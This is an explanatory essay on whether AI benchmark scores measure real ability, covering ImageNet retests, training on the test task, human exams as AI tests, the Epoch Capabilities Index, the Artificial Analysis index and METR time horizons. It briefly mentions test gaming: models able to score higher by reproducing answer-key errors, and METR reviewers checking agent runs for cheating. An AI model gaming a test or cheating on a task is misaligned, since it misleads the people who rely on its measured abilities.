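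There is initial reason to doubt that the scores generalise to new images. For years, researchers tried many ideas on the same test images and kept whatever raised the score. Even if nobody trains a model on those images, this can produce methods that work better on them than on others.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a second test set. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, an image-sharing site the original team had also used, and gave online workers much the same instructions for checking the labels. Then they ran existing models on both sets, giving each model one guess per image.

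| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

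Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. When models were allowed five guesses, the best one's accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, which put a state-of-the-art 2018 model between the competition's 2013 and 2014 winners.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point either way. Overfitting to the old images is also an unlikely explanation. If later researchers had mostly been fitting their methods to those images, their gains would have shrunk on the new ones. Instead the gains grew slightly:

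$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2 .$$

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the original images scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new images by the same amount.

They think the new images were slightly harder, and they have good evidence that small differences in selection matter. For each image, they knew what share of workers had picked it as an example of its class. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they used the images workers picked most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's pick rates as well as they could. The labels were correct in both versions, so the selection method alone moved scores by 14 points, about the full range of scores among the neural networks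 that came after AlexNet.

An ImageNet score doesn't show how accurate a model will be on other photographs, even very similar ones. It also makes little sense to say that a model has passed "human accuracy" if it would score well below that level on a slightly different set of images.

The models' ranking has stayed much the same on quite different images. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt designed the dataset *ImageNot* (2024) to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Its classes are arbitrary, and its images come from the web with captions in place of human labels. When they trained the main methods of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the methods ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

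ImageNet does worst on conceptualisation. Each image has a single label, although about a fifth could reasonably have several. Allowing a model five guesses is meant to make up for this, but it produces odd results. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is counted as right, while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier is counted as wrong, even though all five might be sensible guesses for a photograph of a dog in a street. The organisers also added 90 classes of dog breeds to make the contest harder, but few uses of image classification depend that much on recognising dogs.

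Errors in ImageNet's labels, like those in MMLU's answer key, mattered more as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares the original labels with more careful new ones. For the weaker half of the models, accuracy on the two sets of labels rose together. Among stronger models the relationship weakened, and several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a model could raise its score on the original benchmark by reproducing the errors in its labels.

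Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the inference from ImageNet error rates to error rates in general, but they accept the narrower claim that a model which ranks higher on ImageNet will usually rank higher on other image-classification problems. That is enough to show that the field was making progress, though not how much.

### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, generalises this conclusion in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away and used them rarely. Instead, they put them on the internet, and thousands of people tuned models against them. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed and didn't. He thinks they worked because rankings carry over from one dataset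 to another, though scores don't. A researcher who keeps the method with the higher score therefore usually keeps the better method, even if the score itself is far too high.

Rankings carry over to new images only when the models' scores clearly differ. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places on the new images, but both scored 72.2% there, so their order was luck. On a saturated benchmark, all the leading models have scores this close, and the ranking is about as unreliable as the scores.

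### Models with different training data

The more serious objection to Hardt's argument is that nearly all the evidence for stable rankings comes from models trained on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so one model's training may have prepared it for a test much more than another's.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that a single test set such as ImageNet is a poor basis for comparing image models trained on ImageNet with those trained on captioned images from across the web. Hardt accepts that the objection also applies to language models and compares them to students, one of whom may have crammed for the exam.

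In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of this practice by comparing language models from before November 2023 with later ones, 56 in all. With the same amount of training computation, the later models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K), and the later models' advantage disappeared.

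The later models' higher scores seem to come more from skill at multiple-choice tests than from memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the later models had no clear advantage when the test compared how likely a model found each possible answer. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Being better at multiple-choice tests helps a model on any benchmark in that format.

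Whether this undermines a claim of progress depends on the first of the four steps. The original scores support the claim that the later models, as released, answer such questions better, and someone who just wants answers has no reason to subtract the benefit of practice. But the study is strong evidence, at least for these models and tests, against the claim that developers had found ways to make models learn more from the same amount of computing.

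Equal preparation also makes rankings more consistent across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on practice questions for each benchmark. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

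So rankings of language models are less stable than those of ImageNet models, but a tau of 0.52 still means that a model that does better on one benchmark will usually do better on another. The remedy isn't always practical, because it requires suitable practice questions and permission to train the model. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that lead today's benchmarks.

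### Two common claims in four steps

The procedure also works for indicators that nobody designed as tests. One example is the claim that Claude had the best model because it ranked first in the App Store on 28 February 2026.

The first step is to define "best", for example by claiming that Claude gave better answers than ChatGPT or Gemini. The app-store chart supports that claim only if installs reflect the quality of answers.

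That assumption fails because the Pentagon dispute drove the app's final climb while Claude's model stayed the same. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, this is a failure of conceptualisation, and even an exact download count from Apple wouldn't fix it. The ranking still shows that many Americans installed Claude that weekend.

The argument that models have mastered an ability because they have saturated a benchmark fails at a different step. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% on MATH-500, and someone could have concluded that AI had mastered mathematics. If "mathematics" includes research-level problems, that conclusion requires the model to do as well on new competition problems and other mathematics benchmarks, and the questions to cover the whole subject, including its hardest parts.

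Leading models did about as well on new grade-school problems as on GSM8K, so new problems were probably not the main difficulty, although the same may not hold for MATH-500. The assumption about coverage was false. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than o3, solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. If o3 hadn't memorised the test problems, its score supported the narrower claim that it could solve nearly all competition problems of this kind.

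GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of those FrontierMath problems, so models did gain much of the ability that the claim prematurely attributed to them. Inferring from FrontierMath that AI has mastered mathematics still requires the same assumption about coverage, which has to be supported with evidence from other kinds of mathematical work.

### How often benchmark designers give evidence

Designers could do some of this work when they publish a benchmark. To find out how many do, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, used a language model to narrow down the candidates, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

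Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The standard was fairly lenient, since arguing that the design captured users' intentions better could be enough. Of all the papers, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, 32.4% compared it with human performance, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Many designers were also measuring something that researchers define in different ways. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability or property being measured, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, or about 37% of all the papers. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" is, for example, so a designer has to choose a meaning. But this means that two harmlessness scores may not be comparable.

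The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time:

$$0.5 + 0.524 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76 .$$

Deciding whether a paper offers evidence of validity evidently takes a good deal of judgement. A different team could easily have put the 53.4% figure several points higher or lower, but the gap between it and 16.0% is probably too large for differences in judgement to explain.

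The sample also ends in 2024 and includes only conference papers, so it leaves out newer benchmarks, such as the second version of ARC-AGI, and tests that companies publish only on their own websites. The review can't show whether benchmark design has improved since then.

### Human exams as tests of AI

In the same review, 38.2% of benchmarks took at least some of their questions from human exams or other existing sources. Exams are convenient because experts have already written and checked the questions, and people have some idea of what passing means. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that this familiarity is misleading.

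Test designers choose and weight questions according to how a particular group of people answers them. For a score to mean the same thing in another group, the test must have a property called measurement invariance:

$$P(\text{answers} \mid \text{trait}, \text{group}) = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{trait}) .$$

Two test-takers with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that law students who can recall an obscure rule can usually also tell when a client has left out an important fact. An exam that tests recall is then a rough measure of both skills in students. But a language model may recall the rule because it has read it thousands of times, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would notice the missing fact.

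A chatbot can easily get a human-looking score on a personality test for the wrong reason. These tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. A chatbot that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets 4 for one and 2 for the other, an average of 3. Average human scores are also close to 3, so the chatbot seems to have an ordinary personality even though it just agreed with every statement.

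Sühr and colleagues warn that exam results encourage misplaced trust in AI. They mention reports of a language model taking the American bar exam, and they also mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented. The lawyers' case shows that trusting AI in legal work can go wrong, but not that exam results led them to trust it.

The objection is strongest against claims about human traits. Claiming that a model can answer most bar exam questions requires only the generalisation inference, but claiming that it would make a competent lawyer requires evidence that the skills that go with exam success in people also go with it in models. Agreement with other AI benchmarks isn't enough. Sühr and colleagues point out that benchmarks may agree because larger models with more training do better on everything, and Kearns notes that if all benchmarks agree equally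 well, it is hard to claim that any of them measures a specific ability.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben defends starting from theories of human abilities. People will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever a benchmark's designer intends, so a theory of human reasoning helps keep the technical meaning close to the ordinary one. A widely used theory in psychology breaks reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or planning several steps ahead, and relates it to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers could test whether the same relations hold in language models. They would have an advantage over psychologists, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired or dropping out.

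Freiesleben differs from Sühr and colleagues mainly on where to start. He expects that the relations may differ in language models, and agrees with Zezulka that researchers shouldn't simply give models tests designed for people. Sühr and colleagues want new tests and concepts for AI, but accept that some may overlap with human ones. Starting from human theories seems reasonable as long as researchers check the relations, which few benchmark designers do.

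Sühr and colleagues also discuss a practical reply, which is that benchmarks with weak theoretical foundations have guided machine learning for decades and the field has plainly advanced. ImageNet had poor labels, an odd scoring rule and too many images of dogs, yet the methods that did well on it also did well elsewhere. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a defence of using benchmarks to rank models that learned from the same data, but not of using them to compare models with people, who have learned from very different experience. They see a problem even in comparisons between language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law can raise a model's overall score far more than extra training in chemistry, though nobody would say it had made the model more intelligent.

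## Combining many benchmarks into one capability estimate

An index of several benchmarks depends on how much each one counts, just as MMLU's total depends more on law than on chemistry. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses the scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models.

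### Linking easy tests to hard ones

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that leading models saturate each benchmark too quickly for it to show a long-run trend. To solve this, it links benchmarks of different difficulty through the models that were tested on more than one of them.

The link uses item response theory, which Land and Bikel also used to look for errors in answer keys. A simpler version of their formula gives a model's expected score $P$ on a test as

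$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}} .$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ is now the test's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, or how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula turns a score into a distance between model and test:

$$\theta - d = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P} .$$

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have $a = 1$. A middling model scores 88% on the easy test, so it is 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 12% on the hard test, so it is 2 units below. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder. If a weak model scores 50% on the easy test and a strong model scores 50% on the hard test, the strong model is 4 units ahead, even though the two models have no test in common. The easy test alone would measure strong models poorly, because a model 4 units above its difficulty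 should score 98.2% and one 8 units above should score 99.97%.

The middling model links the two benchmarks well because neither of its scores is extreme. Near the ceiling, a change of one percentage point shifts the ability estimate a lot. A drop from 99% to 98% lowers the estimate by 0.7 units, while a drop from 50% to 49% lowers it by only 0.04.

For a single question that a model gets either right or wrong, the amount of information about the model's ability is

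$$a^2 P(1-P) .$$

The information is $0.25a^2$ for a question the model passes half the time and $0.0099a^2$ for one it passes 99% of the time, about 25 times less. Information adds up across questions, so it takes about 25 questions that the model almost always passes to estimate its ability as precisely as one that it passes half the time.

The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much this matters for the ECI. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on private questions from the hardest part of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The margin grows fivefold partly because the post assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. If the noise shrinks near the ceiling, as the information formula implies, the second margin would be about ±1.7, still more than twice the first.

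### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs to the ECI. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. The inputs include old benchmarks that no longer separate leading models but place earlier models on the same scale. Epoch AI excludes ratings based on votes because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index.

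Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope (the $a$ in the formula) are estimated together. The Bayesian method draws many sets of plausible values, favouring those that fit the scores well. A model's ECI is its average ability over all the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation does not use release dates, companies or computing power.

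Each benchmark also has its own level of noise, $\sigma_b$. Scores on it vary around the expected score $P$ with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{P(1-P)} .$$

A benchmark therefore has the most influence on a model's ECI if its results are consistent and its scores rise steeply with capability near that model's level. Epoch AI chooses which benchmarks to include but doesn't set their weights by hand.

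Ability has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 has 15% more ability than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

What a gain in points does to a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

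| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At 145 | At 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | About 13 |

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 162.5, and its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro followed with 161.7. The intervals are narrowest near the anchors. GPT-5.1, which is just below GPT-5, had one only 2.3 points wide, while StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, could be anywhere from 33 to 72. (For these data Epoch AI used an older method, which refits the index to 500 resampled versions of the results.)

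New results can also change older models' scores, because all the scores are estimated together. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in September 2026, though the model itself presumably hadn't changed.

### The trend since reasoning models

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same rate. A 14-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 95% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to 75% on one as shallow as WeirdML. Some benchmarks will therefore saturate within about a year of becoming useful, even if progress doesn't speed up.

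Extending the line from the September data gives a projected score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5 set the last record in the data in June. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and scored slightly lower than Fable 5. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra.

The size of the acceleration depends on how Epoch AI splits the data. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* used data back to December 2021 and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a rise of about 90%. The newer figures of 6 and 14 are based on data from 2023 onwards, with one line fitted to reasoning models and another to the rest, and imply that the pace more than doubled.

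Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test. It uses four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, and the time horizons of the research organisation METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's record and checked which best predicted the later part, mainly over the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three measures, although several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

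WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a change of pace. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

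### An index with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Its current version, 5.0.1, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | Weight | New in version 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | No |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work across several office apps) | 5% | No |
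| | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | No, but its weight was 10% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source projects) | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks done by typing commands) | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Yes |
| | CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | Replaces CritPt |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and not inventing them) | 15% | Updated |
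| | HLE-Diamond (1,000 exam questions) | 10% | Replaces Humanity's Last Exam |

Version 5 of the index, released in October 2026, dropped GDPval-AA (a test of office work), SciCode (a test of scientific programming) and a test of reasoning over long texts. Including replacements, tests that the previous version didn't use now make up half of the index's weight. The same model's score can therefore change between versions.

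Artificial Analysis replaces tests to keep its index difficult. In version 4.2, announced as an early instalment of version 5, it removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private tests to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, according to a post archived by The Code.

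The choice of weights can matter a good deal for a model with uneven results. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Equal weights give a total of 26.0. The previous version gave the first two categories 30% each and the others 20% each, which would give 28.1 for the same scores. The right weights depend on what someone wants to use the model for, so neither total is more correct.

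Some of the choices, such as how to scale a test's results, are less visible. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing their work, and Artificial Analysis converts the rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Because the test has a 15% weight in the index, a 100-point lead in the rating adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that lead to 1.5 points.

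Artificial Analysis can run every model on the same tests under the same conditions. The ECI mostly uses existing results. This is cheaper and lets it compare models from different years that never took the same test, but differences in set-up can affect the scores. Both indexes need good tests to combine. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI researchers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

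### Ability or model size?

The ECI assumes that each model has a single ability. Other researchers have tried to use benchmark scores to find out how many abilities models have and what they are. Kearns argues that the two main methods fail because neither correctly separates a model's abilities from its size.

Latent factor models come from research on human intelligence. When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, these models attribute the pattern to a shared ability, called a factor. But larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main factor may reflect little more than size. An invented example shows how this can happen:

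| Model | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 40 | 30 |
| Small B | 30 | 40 |
| Large C | 80 | 70 |
| Large D | 70 | 80 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.88 across all four models, which looks like evidence of one strong general ability. But when two models are the same size, the one that is better at mathematics is worse at language.

The second method builds on scaling laws, which predict performance from model size, data and computing power. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with a summary of a model's benchmark scores and used that to predict its results on other tasks. Their technique, principal component analysis, finds the few combinations of scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. It does not correct for measurement error, so some of the ability it measures may be luck or the effect of faulty questions. Kearns argues that, as a result,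 the estimates fit the benchmarks at hand too closely and work less well on new ones. The main component also correlates with model size.

Kearns' alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two methods. In outline,

$$\text{abilities} = f(\text{size}) + \text{other differences}, \qquad \text{scores} = g(\text{abilities}) + \text{measurement error} .$$

In the invented example, this structure would attribute the 40-point gap between small and large models to size but could still treat the 10-point differences between models of the same size as real differences in ability.

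Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that anyone can download, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The combined model did better than the factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it no longer contained the dominant factor that had tracked size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model. This is good evidence that allowing for both size and error helps. But the leaderboard covers older open models, and the tasks all come from one benchmark, so the abilities that Kearns found may not describe today's leading models. Applying the method to those models would also require their sizes, which companies often keep secret.

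A factor that correlates with model size may still measure capability, just as a test whose scores rise closely with children's age may still measure arithmetic. Removing the effect of size from an estimate of how far AI has advanced would remove much of the progress. Kearns' objection matters more for the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular, since scores on reasoning benchmarks may correlate only because larger models score higher on every benchmark.

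### Whether a point is always the same amount

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. Epoch AI's notes on the index explain that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The theory here is the S-shaped formula, and other scales fit the scores exactly as well. If $s = e^{\theta}$ is a model's strength and $D = e^{d}$ is a benchmark's, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{s^a}{s^a + D^a} .$$

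With $a = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, except that a benchmark takes the place of the opposing model. If $\theta$ rises by the same amount each year, $s$ is multiplied by the same factor each year, so steady progress on one scale is exponential growth on the other. Both formulas predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so we can't use the scores to decide which description is right.

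Epoch AI's own comparison with time horizons has the same effect. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year, which is a straight line on the ECI, corresponds to a roughly sevenfold increase in time horizon each year.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others can turn any record that only rises into a straight line. The best models reached about 137 points around the time reasoning models appeared. If, for example, each point above 137 counted as only 6/14 of a point, the measured progress of reasoning models would be 6 points a year instead of 14, the same rate as for earlier models.

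To predict the same scores on the altered scale, every benchmark's curve would need a kink at the same level of ability. Epoch AI's formula is a better default because it describes 41 benchmarks with one simple S-shape. The formula also doesn't always produce acceleration. Epoch AI used a version of it for WeirdML and found none. But benchmarks follow the S-shape only approximately, and a formula that describes scores simply does not necessarily measure ability in equal units.

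Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether their method could detect acceleration, and it reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. This is useful if the scale is right, but the simulation can't test that, because what counts as a doubling depends on which scale they chose.

Some comparisons avoid the problem because they use only the order of the scores. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that level, in March, so by this measure Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Stretching the scale would change the number of points between the models but not the number of months. Claims about who leads, or how long others take to catch up, therefore need fewer assumptions than a claim that ability is growing twice as fast.

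### One number for uneven abilities

If two tests have the same difficulty, slope and noise, a specialist model that scores 90% on one and 10% on the other gets the same ability estimate as a model that scores 50% on both. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and Ho and colleagues call the assumption of a single number "over-simplified".

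They defend it by saying that the rankings match their experience of using the models. The results of Desai and colleagues give some support, since models that did well on one kind of capability benchmark generally did well on the others. Using one number therefore loses fairly little information in broad comparisons between typical models. But if those correlations come largely from model size, as Kearns argues, they may be a poor guide to a small model trained for one purpose.

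Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to. But these scores can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming, because Epoch AI scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

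A general index can leave out most of a field, such as cybersecurity. The ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cybersecurity score. Someone who wanted to know whether a model could break into a company's network would learn little from its general ECI, even with narrow margins of error or a better formula.

### Errors that averaging keeps

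Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This works if their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. If benchmarks share a flaw, adding more of them helps much less. Suppose that $n$ benchmarks each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average is

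$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}} .$$

If each of 41 benchmarks has an error of $\sigma = 5$ points, their average has an error of 0.8 points when the errors are independent and 2.8 points when the correlation between them is 0.3. With that correlation, adding more benchmarks cannot reduce the error below 2.7 points.

Benchmarks are likely to share errors. Developers may report only their better results, and they can train models for the format of benchmarks in general, as the study of practice on multiple-choice questions found. Most benchmarks also test work that is easy to grade. The ECI's margins of error don't account for these problems, because they describe how precisely the scores determine the index, not whether the scores reflect ability.

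Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results. Artificial Analysis's private tests make it harder to train models on the answers. Neither approach helps much if all the tests leave out the same kind of work.

A bias that raises benchmark scores distorts comparisons between models mainly when it affects some models more than others. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, ECI scores understate how far these models are behind the leading closed ones.

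## Whether measured gains carry over to real work

An employer can't tell from a 14-point gain on the ECI which additional jobs a model could do. METR instead measures progress in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimates a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025.

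*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon would grow tenfold in a year at that rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

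### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's first set had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored by computer. Sixty-six take a person less than a minute, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. One of these, working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour. The other seven are machine-learning projects that take eight hours each.

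The human times come mainly from skilled professionals whom METR paid to do the tasks as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Most of the longest tasks have no such timings, so METR relies on estimates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. Each model gets six independent runs at every task, with software that gives it tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve for the chance $P$ that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

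$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}} .$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, but uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from models' scores. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6. A model with a 10-hour horizon should then complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks.

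The hours in a model's time horizon describe how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI agent can work on its own, as people often assume. Agents usually finish much faster. An agent with a 50% success rate may still consistently succeed or fail at particular tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where running it again would have helped.

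### Running out of long tasks

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is almost seven times the estimate.

To get such an interval, METR draws many random samples from its tasks and results, refits the curve to each, and looks at how much the horizon varies. If the set has few tasks that the model fails, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends mostly on the model's results on shorter tasks. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and there are hardly any longer ones. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 10.6 hours. If a sample puts its success rate at 60%, the horizon is 6.4 hours, and at 80% it is 19.8 hours. A sample that also makes the curve flatter gives an even longer horizon. METR's measure has the same saturation problem even though its scale has no highest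 score, because its tasks have a maximum length.

In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval for Opus 4.6 was still too wide.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. After METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, it put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That month METR (2026) reported that excluding its public tasks, about 15% of the set, would lower that horizon by 40%, to around 7 hours. Other recent models scored about the same without them. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on the public machine-learning projects, which may reflect real skill at such projects or some familiarity with these particular ones. Other reasonable curves lowered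 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of labor, because people have to complete them first to establish how long they take. Having two people time each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

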